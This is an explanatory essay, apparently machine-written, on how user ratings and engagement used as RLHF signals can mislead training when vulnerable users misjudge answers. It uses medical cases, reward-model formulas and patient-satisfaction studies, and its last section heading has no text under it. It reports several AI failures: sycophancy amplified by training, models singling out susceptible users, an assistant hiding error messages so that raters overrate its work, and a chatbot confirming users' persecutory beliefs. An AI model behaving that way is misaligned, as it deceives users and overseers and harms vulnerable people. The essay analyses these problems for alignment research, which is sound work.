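# User feedback as a training signal when vulnerable users cannot judge whether they were helped

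## What user feedback is and why the ability to judge matters

User feedback is any record of how people respond to an AI chatbot's answers, such as which of two answers they chose, whether they pressed a thumbs-up button, or how often they came back. Developers use these records to train new models and to decide which version to release. The records measure approval, meaning that someone liked, chose or returned to an answer. Approval is different from benefit, which is what the answer did for the person's health, money, knowledge, relationships or other interests. Approval is a fair stand-in for benefit as long as people can tell whether an answer helped them. Often they can, as when someone asks for a spreadsheet formula and it works. The problem is with people who cannot tell, especially when a lot depends on the answer.

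*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man in Switzerland who could not judge whether he had been helped. He had an episode of double vision after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The doctor who had performed the procedure considered this a harmless after-effect and told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency room if it came back. When it did, the man already suspected a stroke, but he hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. He asked ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) whether visual disturbance was possible after such a procedure. ChatGPT answered that it was, that he should tell his doctor, and that in most cases the disturbance was temporary and improved on its own. Relieved, he stayed at home. About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called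 an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that can precede a full stroke. He recovered and went home after two days. He later complained that he had not fully understood what the doctors told him, and he praised ChatGPT's assessment of the risk as "valuable, precise and understandable".

Saenger and colleagues do not mention a thumbs rating, but given that opinion, the man would probably have pressed thumbs-up. The developer would then have received positive feedback on an answer that kept him at home during an emergency. A doctor had already made the same mistake, and the man's question left out the word "stroke", so the chatbot was not solely at fault. When Saenger and colleagues repeated the question with that word included, ChatGPT warned against any delay in seeking care.

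GPT-3.5 is out of date, and newer systems fail in different places. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports a test of OpenAI's consumer health product, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. The product recognised strokes but advised too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies. For instance, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a clinician within 24 to 48 hours. In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a near-fatal blood clot in the lungs, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. OpenAI says it does not intend the chatbot to replace medical professionals.

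### Three signals and where they enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made chatbots like ChatGPT possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) outlines a process in which developers train a model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers, use those preferences to train a second model to predict human approval, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from this second model, called the reward model. Preference data was the original input, but once chatbots had many users, developers could add thumbs ratings and engagement metrics.

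| Signal | Who judges | What they see | When | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Usually a paid rater, sometimes a user | The conversation so far and two or more answers | Straight after reading | Reward model, or evaluation only |
| Thumbs rating | Any user who cares to press the button | One answer, plus their own situation | During the conversation or just after it | Reward model, direct training, comparison test |
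| Engagement metric | Nobody; the developer counts what users do | Users see their own conversations, and nobody asks their opinion | Over days or weeks | Mostly the comparison test |

Raters who produce preference data usually mark a scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better", and developers often reduce the mark to a plain win for one answer. The standard reward model gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B at

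$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores mean that a rater is equally likely to pick either answer, and if answer A scores two points higher, a rater should pick it about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' actual choices. The scores depend only on those choices, so if raters comparing answers about double vision tend to prefer the soothing one, soothing answers end up with higher scores. An answer can win without being correct because, as Lambert points out, it only has to be preferred to the alternative.

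What the developer asks raters to look for also matters. *CharacterFlywheel*, a Meta paper by Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), used trained annotators to rank replies from AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger by how engaging they were. A paid rater reading a stranger's conversation has no stake in the answer and never learns how things turned out. That distance may have an advantage. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who writes a prompt should also choose between the answers, since a separate judge may be less open to flattery.

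A user who gives a thumbs rating knows their own situation but has no second answer to compare. Developers can train a chatbot directly on these up-or-down labels, with a method such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or they can train a reward model on them first. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta on a similar signal, the heart that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. The training data counted a message with a heart as a success and any other message as a failure. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that live users gave, which Han and colleagues consider good enough to help decide which versions to release. However, the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual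 ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals because users seldom give hearts to refusals.

Meta chose the heart partly because it correlated with return visits. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week; for thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. Meta was using one sign of approval to justify another, and Han and colleagues report no check of either against how the answers affected users.

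Developers use engagement metrics mainly in A/B tests, in which they assign users at random to the current model or a new one and compare the results. Nie and colleagues ran such a test for every model update, usually giving each model 10% of traffic and measuring the results over one week. They measured breadth, the average share of periods in that week in which a user was active, and depth, the average amount of use among people who used the product. No training method can optimize such metrics directly, so developers use reward models as proxies. Annotators' preferences supplied the main reward, while predictions of whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up helped to select training examples. Seven of the eight models that Meta released this way raised engagement.

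OpenAI uses all three signals. Before a release, it looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns from a small group of users, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The same post discloses that the GPT-4o update of April 2025 used thumbs data as an extra reward. OpenAI withdrew that update within days because the model flattered its users. The company has since said that it does not measure success by time spent, but it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), a return visit shows that the product is "useful enough to come back to".

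User approval is now one input among several. OpenAI's reward signals also cover correctness, safety and agreement with the company's written principles for model behaviour. In mathematics and programming, developers can reward answers that a program has checked. Models also write much of the training material, and Lambert judges that this synthetic data has largely replaced human writing as the source of example answers. He finds the evidence on preferences more mixed, because AI-generated preferences do about as well as human ones in academic work, yet the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. How those companies balance the two is not public. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and academic partners, describes human feedback as still central.

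The weight given to each signal matters, as well as the choice of signals. When Han and colleagues gave hearts a weight of 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, the chatbot received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. User approval probably has the most influence where no program can check the answer, such as advice to a frightened patient. However, OpenAI has also worked with more than 90 physicians on scoring guides for complex conversations.

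### Why a person may misjudge help

Judging ability is the probability that a person prefers the answer that benefits them more. It can fail for four quite different reasons.

Sometimes the person giving feedback cannot see what the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that fails to install some software and hides the error message. The user sees no error and so prefers this attempt to one that showed it. Users face a milder version of this problem when they give a thumbs-up to an answer based on web pages they never saw.

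In other cases everything is on the screen, but the person lacks the knowledge to check it. A patient with diabetic ketoacidosis who reads that an appointment within 48 hours is soon enough would need some medical training to spot the mistake.

Users may also realise only later that a response did not help them. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found that some users sent personal messages Claude had drafted, then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". A rating given when the draft appeared would have missed this regret, and most preference data is collected as soon as a response appears.

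User feedback is hard to interpret when an answer has changed the judgement the person uses to rate it. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them, and the users took each confirmation as further proof. A high rating from one of these users would partly result from the answer's effect on their judgement.

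These problems need different remedies. Showing the model's work helps with hidden errors, an expert can supply missing knowledge, and a follow-up question a month later can catch delayed effects. But a follow-up does little for someone whose beliefs have shifted in the meantime, and that person may well rate the answer higher the second time. The Swiss patient's trouble looks like a simple mix of missing knowledge and delay, yet he was still praising the chatbot after his hospital stay, so waiting for the outcome might not have corrected his rating.

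### Vulnerability and judging ability

A vulnerable user is someone whom a bad answer can harm more than it would most people, because of illness, crisis, isolation, age, poverty or low literacy. Vulnerability is therefore about how much the quality of an answer affects the person. It is separate from the ability to judge that quality, which some vulnerable users have and others lack.

Phoebe Tesoriere, a 23-year-old from Cardiff, had been misdiagnosed for years when she entered her symptoms into ChatGPT. It suggested hereditary spastic paraplegia, a rare inherited disease, and genetic testing confirmed it, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Aids in Correct Diagnosis of Rare Disease* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. She was ill and had a lot at stake, and she used the answer better than a poor judge would have. Dave deBronkart, a cancer survivor who writes about patients and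 AI, says in a report from the radio station WYSU (2026) that he often hears of chatbots picking out the symptoms that distinguish a rare condition from a common one. People who have lived with an illness for years can know it very well.

Warren Tierney, by contrast, is a trained psychologist. Futurism's *License to Kill* recounts how he asked ChatGPT about a sore throat that kept getting worse, was told that cancer was "highly unlikely", and later learned that he had stage-four cancer. Psychology is of limited use in assessing a throat, and more generally, education and professional standing carry over poorly from one subject to another.

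Stories like these show that vulnerability and poor judgment don't always go together, but they reach the press because they are unusual, so they don't show how often the two occur separately. Vulnerable people may be worse at judging an answer because low literacy makes it harder to check, isolated people lack friends who might object to it, and frightened people have a motive to believe good news. They could also be better at judging, since people with much to lose may check more carefully and patients learn a lot during a long illness.

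If vulnerability is defined partly by poor judgment, vulnerable users are poor judges by definition. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, using a scale that reserves its lowest level for users with "good judgment capacity" and its highest for those whose capacity is severely compromised. The figure is a useful estimate of how many people in distress talk to chatbots, but it is not evidence that they judge answers worse than other people do.

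One empirical question is whether vulnerable users are worse than others at judging whether they were helped. Developers generally give every rating the same weight, regardless of how much the rater stood to lose. If the users with the most at stake are also the worst judges, a high average rating can hide the most harmful errors. If everyone misjudges to a similar degree, singling out vulnerable users will not make feedback a reliable training signal.

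It also matters whether users' mistakes are random or tend to favour harmful answers. Random mistakes affect good and bad answers equally, so they weaken the signal, but more ratings can make up for it. Systematic mistakes favour one kind of answer, such as a reassuring one, and can reverse the signal. When that happens, more ratings only strengthen the reward model's preference for the wrong answer.

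## Theory: when ratings from poor judges mislead training

A short calculation shows how much it matters if the people with most at stake are also the worst judges. Suppose that one of two answers is better for everyone. A user's stakes, $s$, are how much better off that answer leaves them than the other one would, and their judging ability, $q$, is the probability that they pick it. If everyone votes once, the better answer's expected share of the vote is the average judging ability, $E[q]$. A developer who cared about benefit would rather count each vote in proportion to the voter's stakes, which gives $E[sq]/E[s]$. Since covariance is defined as $\mathrm{Cov}(s,q) = E[sq] - E[s]E[q]$, dividing by $E[s]$ and rearranging gives

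$$\frac{E[sq]}{E[s]} = E[q] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,q)}{E[s]}$$

If people with more at stake judge worse, the covariance is negative and the plain vote gives too favorable an estimate. The estimate is too unfavorable if they judge better.

Suppose a hundred users have a worrying symptom. Answer A is to see a doctor today, which is right but unwelcome. Answer B is that the symptom will pass, which is reassuring but wrong. Ninety of the users have a minor condition. They gain 1 from A and 0 from B, so each has a stake of 1 in which answer is chosen, and 70% of them choose A. The other ten are seriously ill. They gain 20 from A and lose 20 from B, so each has a stake of 40, but only 20% of them choose A. Answer A wins 65% of the vote, but the users who chose it hold only 143 of the 490 total stakes, or 29%.

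So far the overoptimistic vote has done no damage. A developer who has to give everyone the same answer will pick A, and the total benefit is +290, the best available. The trouble starts if the model can recognise the ten, perhaps from the frightened wording of their messages. Giving each group the answer it prefers lifts approval from 65% to 71% and cuts the benefit to -110. Training that looks only at approval will favour this change. (Models can learn to single out susceptible users even when these are only 2% of the total, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found with simulated users.)

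| Case | A's share of the vote | Weighted by stakes | What approval favours | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 65% | 29% | A for all | +290 |
| Model recognises the ten | 65% | 29% | A for the ninety, B for the ten | -110 |
| The ten choose at random | 68% | 54% | A for the ninety, neither for the ten | +290 if the ten also get A |
| Sixty poor judges out of 100 | 40% | 21% | B for all | -1,200 |

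If the ten chose at random, the covariance would still be negative, but training would not favour B, because giving it to them would not raise approval. If 60 of the 100 people asking about a topic were poor judges who chose B, A would get only 40% of the vote and B would win, even if the model could not recognise the poor judges. With these numbers, the tipping point is 40 poor judges in 100.

A correlation between high stakes and poor judgment therefore misleads training only if two other conditions hold. The poor judges must tend to prefer the wrong answer. In addition, either the model must be able to tell users or topics apart, or some topic must have enough poor judges for their ratings to outweigh everyone else's.

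### Votes leave out the stakes

Real developers have no figures for stakes, and the standard reward model makes an optimistic assumption in their place. Applied to a single user, with benefit in place of the score, its formula sets judging ability at

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how closely the user's choices follow their benefit. For any positive $\beta$, judging ability rises with stakes. At $\beta = 1$, the users with stakes of 1 would choose correctly 73% of the time, and the seriously ill users practically always. In other words, the formula takes the covariance to be positive. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, defend it on the ground that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. That seems right for choices between familiar things, such as the apples and bananas in their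 illustration. It seems much less safe when the illness that raises the stakes also makes people want to hear that they are fine.

Training on votes can fall far short of the best achievable average benefit even if the formula is right about every user. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that it is, put each person's benefit on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculate the worst-case shortfall. The shortfall arises because the curve flattens, so someone with ten times as much at stake gets less than ten times the influence. At $\beta = 5$, a user with the maximum at stake picks correctly 99% of the time. Yet if each user supplies one comparison, their lower bound implies that no training method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average benefit. RLHF can do considerably worse, especially when training also has to keep the model close to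 its starting point. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so the typical loss may be much smaller.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example of ratings misleading training even though nobody misjudges anything. A chatbot helps high school students apply to college, and its developer asks customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather see something else, so training removes information that poorer students badly need.

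Suppose that 80 students each lose 1 unit of benefit from the information and 20 students each gain 20. The students would vote against it 80 to 20, although it would raise total benefit by 320. If the 20 students gained only 2 each, the votes would be the same, but the information would lower total benefit by 40. This is the intuition behind a theorem in the paper that even with unlimited comparisons, no algorithm can always work out which answer has the higher average benefit.

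Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled raters' preferences learns to rank answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers a given answer to another answer from the pool. The proof assumes unlimited data, uniformly random pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores. Borda count reflects how often people prefer an answer and gives too little weight to how much it matters to them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out a result familiar from voting theory, that an answer can lose under Borda count even if it would beat every other answer head to head.

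### Random and systematic error

Random error is fairly harmless, and a formula in *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows why. Let $\mu$ be how often a user would choose answer A when paying full attention, and let $\eta$ be their attentiveness, from 0 to 1. They then choose A with probability

$$P(A) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A user who would choose A 70% of the time with full attention, but whose attentiveness is only 0.1, chooses it 52% of the time. A's lead over B shrinks to a tenth of its size, so a developer needs roughly a hundred times as many ratings to detect it with the same confidence. But no degree of inattention makes the user choose B more often than A, so this model can't describe a user who leans towards the wrong answer.

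Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a more general version. If the errors in people's judgments are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the reward model ranks answers by average benefit. The demanding condition is that the distribution be the same for every answer. It fails when frightened people overrate reassuring answers, no matter how many of them vote.

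Error that looks random may also be biased in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the more inconsistent half of annotators rated harm about 13 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the other half. In small samples of the kind common in RLHF, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, which is some evidence against the idea that unreliable raters form a recognisable group. However, these annotators were rating other people's prompts, so the results may not apply to sick people who misjudge advice.

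Training can then enlarge a systematic error well beyond its size in the votes. In the usual idealisation, training multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by a factor that grows with its score:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)}$$

Here $k$ is the strength of the optimisation. The ten seriously ill users prefer B by four to one, which gives B a score advantage of about 1.39 if the reward model can distinguish them from other users. Suppose the original model gave them B 5% of the time. That share rises to 17% at $k = 1$ and 77% at $k = 3$.

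Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this idealisation in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to work out when training makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. Agreement increases exactly when it has a positive covariance with the factor $e^{k\,r(y)}$ across the original model's own answers. Under weak optimisation, this means that agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. They trace this score gap to raters who, on average, favour agreement over correction. The average is over log-odds, so a few strongly rejected answers can outweigh many mild preferences the other way. The effect fades if the original model almost never agrees with the false belief, because training then has little agreement to amplify.

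They measured how common the gap is using factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several candidate responses made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the reward models favoured the correcting responses on most of the questions.

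Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, since that person shares the misconception. They have not tested this. If they are right, thumbs ratings should be more biased than independent raters' judgments, because the user who presses the button nearly always wrote the prompt.

Checking how well a reward model predicts people's choices may miss the problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the score into true acceptability and a spurious part, and constructs a two-answer example where training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward had looked predictive.

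### Raters who see only part of the work

People's ratings can be systematically wrong even when they are neither afraid nor ignorant. Lang and colleagues, who gave the example of the hidden error message, model a person who sees only some of what an assistant did, forms beliefs about the rest, and prefers whichever attempt seems better given those beliefs. Standard training then produces the behaviour that looks best to this person.

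Lang and colleagues prove that if the best-looking behaviour differs from the truly best behaviour, it must have at least one of two faults. The first is deceptive inflation, where the assistant makes the person overestimate the results more than they would under the truly best behaviour, for example by hiding the error message. The second is overjustification, where the assistant gives up real value to keep the person from underestimating the results. In their example, a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log, so the assistant prints a long report that the user would rather not have. Which fault appears depends partly on how suspicious the person is. Someone who trusts an empty log too much rewards the assistant for hiding errors, while someone too suspicious of it rewards unwanted reports, so telling raters to be more sceptical can replace one fault with the other.

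The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a single person with fixed beliefs whose choices otherwise follow the standard formula, and observations that are always the same for a given event. Lang and colleagues regard the formula as optimistic, since real people make other mistakes too. This source of error affects everyone who can't see the work, not only vulnerable users, because an expert is misled as easily as a novice when a log is missing.

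A developer who knew exactly what the person believed could try to correct the feedback for those beliefs. But the feedback may still fit several accounts of what the person values, and under some of them an AI would do best by hiding errors. In four toy tests, standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that corrected for the person's beliefs found it three times, once by luck. The follow-up paper *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) does not settle how to choose among the remaining accounts.

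### Raters of unequal expertise

Another approach is to identify who judges well and rely on their ratings. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, replace the constant $\beta$ in the standard formula with a value that depends on both the rater and the question. This fits cases like the trained psychologist who could not assess his own sore throat. They simulated four raters, each reliable in a different area, and used their feedback to train agents on two control tasks. An agent learning to walk scored 259 on average when the algorithm chose raters at random and 890 when it always chose the most expert rater. For balancing a pole on a cart, the scores were 396 and 756, though with a wide spread across only five runs.

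These gains depend on the algorithm knowing each rater's true expertise on every question, which no developer knows. The simulated raters also never did worse than chance, so all of their error was random. Freedman and colleagues later added the cost of asking each rater and a way to estimate reliability from past choices, but they still assumed that all raters agree on what is valuable.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, allow for raters who are systematically wrong. Their method learns a trust value for each rater along with the rewards. Reliable raters get positive values, noisy raters get values near zero, and consistently wrong raters get negative values, so training reverses their votes and learns from them.

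However, reversing every reward and every trust value together leaves all the method's predictions unchanged. Nobody can tell from the data alone whether most raters are right or wrong, so Hosseini and colleagues have to assume that most are reliable. In simulations where this was true, the method found the correct direction about 99% of the time. On a topic where 60 of 100 users lean towards the reassuring answer, it would probably rate the other 40 as unreliable. It also gives each rater a single trust value, which doesn't suit someone who is good at judging answers about spreadsheets but bad at judging answers about symptoms.

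Siththaranjan and colleagues have the more modest aim of flagging disagreement, using a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. When they mixed ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness, the share of variation the model could explain fell to 0.53, from 0.89 and 0.77 for the separate sets. A developer could then send contested answers to an expert. But this method would miss a mistake that nearly all raters make, because their ratings would agree.

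### Credence goods

Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added this category to search goods and experience goods. Buyers can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before buying them, and can judge experience goods, such as wine, once they try them (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Car repairs and medical treatment are standard examples of credence goods. After a repair, the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

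A chatbot's spreadsheet formula is an experience good, because the user can tell whether it works by trying it. Reassurance about a symptom is often a credence good, because even if the symptom fades, the user doesn't know whether the answer was sound or lucky. Training on ratings given in hindsight doesn't help with harms the user never sees.

Competition doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model a competitive market in which customers can't assess the service before or after buying it, and prove that it has no equilibrium without fraud. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports that real markets often do better than such models predict, partly because many experts are more honest than pure self-interest would make them. It also describes liability rules as the one institution that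 reliably sustains these markets, despite imperfect enforcement. That makes sense, because liability depends on what happened to the customer rather than on the customer's opinion of the service.

The analogy is imperfect because the seller in these models knows what the customer needs and may profit from hiding it. An AI developer may not know which answers do harm, and a chatbot can become more reassuring without anyone intending it.

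### When the people harmed do not rate

All of the calculations above assume that everyone votes, whereas in practice very few users rate anything. Let $a$ be the share of users who are satisfied, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users leave a rating. The share of positive ratings that the developer sees is

$$\frac{a\,r_+}{a\,r_+ + (1-a)\,r_-}$$

Suppose 57% of ratings are positive. If satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often, 57% of users are satisfied. If dissatisfied users respond three times as often, 80% are satisfied, and if they respond half as often, 40% are. Collecting more ratings makes the 57% more precise but doesn't show which of these cases is true.

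Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because whether a rating exists depends on what it is supposed to measure. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated the problem on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. Depending on the strength of the bias, the raw average was off from the true share of good answers by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical correction cut the error to between 4 and 13 points when it used rough outside knowledge of how often people respond. The versions they tested without that knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points.

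Morandi and Viswanathan assume that dissatisfied users respond more often than satisfied ones. This is plausible for a coding tool that breaks, but someone who followed bad medical advice may be in hospital or may have stopped using the product. If the people harmed respond less often, a correction based on their assumption moves the estimate the wrong way. Even a perfect correction would recover only how much all users approved, not how much they benefited.

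Treating silence as disapproval doesn't work either. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) covers signals such as whether a user copies an answer. People often copy a satisfying answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from an open conversation, even one they liked. A reward model trained to count silence as failure will therefore give lower scores to whole kinds of conversation for reasons unrelated to quality.

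It also matters which of the harmed users stop voting. If all ten of the seriously ill users in the worked example stop, A's share rises from 65% to 70%, because eight mistaken votes disappear. The developer then has no data about these users, but their votes no longer push the model to give them B. If only the two who chose A stop voting, perhaps because they went to a doctor and never came back to the app, A's overall share falls only from 65% to 64%, and a developer watching the average would not notice. But within the group, support for A drops from 20% to zero, so a model that can recognise these users now learns from votes that all favour the wrong answer.

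## Studies of patients and students who rate their own care and teaching

To test whether people with more at stake are worse judges of a service, researchers need both people's opinions of it and a measure of its quality that doesn't depend on those opinions. Medicine and education have both. Hospitals and universities have used ratings for decades to assess doctors and lecturers, and sometimes to set their pay, so researchers have had good reason to check the ratings against medical records, deaths and exam results.

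### Patients' ratings and the quality of their care

Chang and colleagues (2006), in *Patients' global ratings of their health care*, studied 236 people aged 65 or over in two American managed-care plans who were at risk of declining health. They scored 13 months of each person's care, largely from medical records, on 207 indicators of good treatment for 22 conditions, including pneumonia and heart disease. The patients rated their care about 9 out of 10 on average, but the records showed that they had received 55% of the recommended care, according to a press release from RAND (2006), the research organisation behind the study.

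Those two averages are on different scales, so they don't contradict each other. The comparison between patients is more informative. After adjusting for patient and clinical factors, Chang and colleagues found that patients whose doctors communicated better gave higher ratings, but that technical quality had no significant association with ratings. A sample of 236 could easily miss a weak association. All the patients were old and vulnerable, so the study can't show whether healthier people would have judged better.

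The pattern also appears outside American managed care. *Comparison of Perceived and Technical Healthcare Quality in Primary Health Facilities*, a study in Ghana, found a correlation of -0.10 between clients' ratings and technical quality, which is close to no relationship. The correlation for the staff's own ratings was 0.46. Medical training probably explains part of that gap, though staff may also know what inspectors look for.

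The wording of the question may also matter. *Patient-reported experience and quality of care for people with schizophrenia* compares patients' answers with an audit of the organisations treating them. Patients' ratings of their own mental health outcome had a correlation of 0.33 with the overall audit score, while their satisfaction ratings had a non-significant correlation of 0.21. The difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. Still, the answers of people with a severe mental illness tracked the quality of their care at least modestly, which is evidence against assuming that the most vulnerable patients have nothing reliable to report.

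### Whether satisfied patients come to harm

The best-known evidence that higher ratings can accompany worse outcomes is *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012). The study followed 51,946 American adults from a national survey and measured their satisfaction in the first year with four questions about how doctors communicated and one overall rating. In the second year, the most satisfied quarter had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission than the least satisfied quarter, and their care cost 8.8% more. Among the 36,428 people whose survival could be tracked, over an average of 3.9 years, the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of dying than the least satisfied (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

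Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that do little good and some harm. Another possible explanation is that sicker people rely more on their doctors, like them better and die sooner. To check this, the researchers excluded patients who had three or more chronic diseases and rated their own health as poor, and the excess risk of death rose to 44%.

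*Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012), a letter to the journal, offered several methodological explanations for the result. Slides from UCLA (2016) call the effect implausibly large, since it implies that a good experience with doctors is more dangerous than a major chronic illness. They also point out that better health care could have prevented only 21% of the deaths. If care affected only those deaths, high satisfaction would have to more than double the risk of them to produce a 26% increase overall. A reanalysis of the same data found the association only for deaths that care could not have prevented, the reverse of what harmful care should produce. Patients' opinions also changed quickly, with more than half of those who had the best experiences reporting worse ones a year later.

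Members of the original team returned to the question in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), which counted deaths within two years among a larger sample of 92,952 people. After they adjusted for age, income and other social factors, the most satisfied patients were no more likely to die than the least satisfied (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.14). When they also adjusted for health status, the odds ratio rose to 1.57, and the association held only among women.

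That jump may come from the adjustment, because the health measures are self-reported. Optimistic people may rate both their health and their doctors highly. Matching patients on self-rated health would then pair each satisfied patient with a dissatisfied one who is healthier, and the satisfied patients would die more often regardless of their care. Jerant and colleagues conclude that characteristics of the more satisfied women may explain the result. On balance, these studies provide weak evidence that pleasing patients raises their risk of death and no evidence that satisfied patients live longer.

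### Antibiotics that patients don't need

Prescriptions for coughs and colds offer a cleaner test because the right answer is known. Viruses cause most of these infections, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Cleveland Clinic researchers looked at 8,437 video consultations for respiratory infections, 66% of which ended in an antibiotic prescription. Healthcare Dive reported that 91% of patients prescribed an antibiotic gave the visit the top rating, compared with 86% of those prescribed another drug and 72% of those prescribed nothing.

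Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, repeated the comparison at a company that trains its clinicians to explain why an antibiotic won't help. They included only diagnoses for which antibiotics are never indicated and excluded patients with other relevant conditions, leaving 47,695 rated visits.

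| Outcome of the visit | Share of visits | Five-star ratings | One-star ratings | Adjusted odds of five stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 14.8% | 97.7% | 0.1% | 2.56 |
| Other prescription | 62.2% | 95.6% | 0.4% | 1.55 |
| No prescription | 23.0% | 92.4% | 2.4% | 1 (reference) |

Kambam and colleagues doubt that differences this small matter when nearly everyone gives five stars. For a human clinician they are probably right, and the low prescribing rate shows that a practice can withhold antibiotics and keep its ratings. But small differences can matter when a system is optimised for ratings. Suppose a developer took a chatbot with these prescribing rates and trained it on the five-star ratings. Under the idealised formula from the theory above, with the adjusted log-odds as scores, the share of visits ending in an antibiotic would rise from 15% to 24% at an optimisation strength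 of $k = 1$, and to 49% at $k = 3$. This assumes that the prescription caused the higher rating, which an observational study can't establish. For example, patients who received antibiotics were much more likely to have a diagnosis of bronchitis, which was associated with higher ratings even after adjustment.

The preference for antibiotics also seems to be limited to certain patients. In *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of people with acute coughs in several countries, 95% were satisfied, and those who received antibiotics were no more satisfied overall than those who didn't. Only patients who had hoped for antibiotics were less satisfied when they didn't get them. A chatbot can often infer such a hope from how someone phrases a question, as with the ten seriously ill users in the worked example.

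Unnecessary care does not generally win approval, either. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* compares American primary care doctors by how much care of little benefit their patients received. Doctors whose patients received more of it did not get meaningfully better ratings, and patients of the doctors at the top of the range complained more about appointments running late. Perhaps patients notice when they get an antibiotic they wanted but barely notice an unneeded blood test.

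### Why good experiences can still go with safe care

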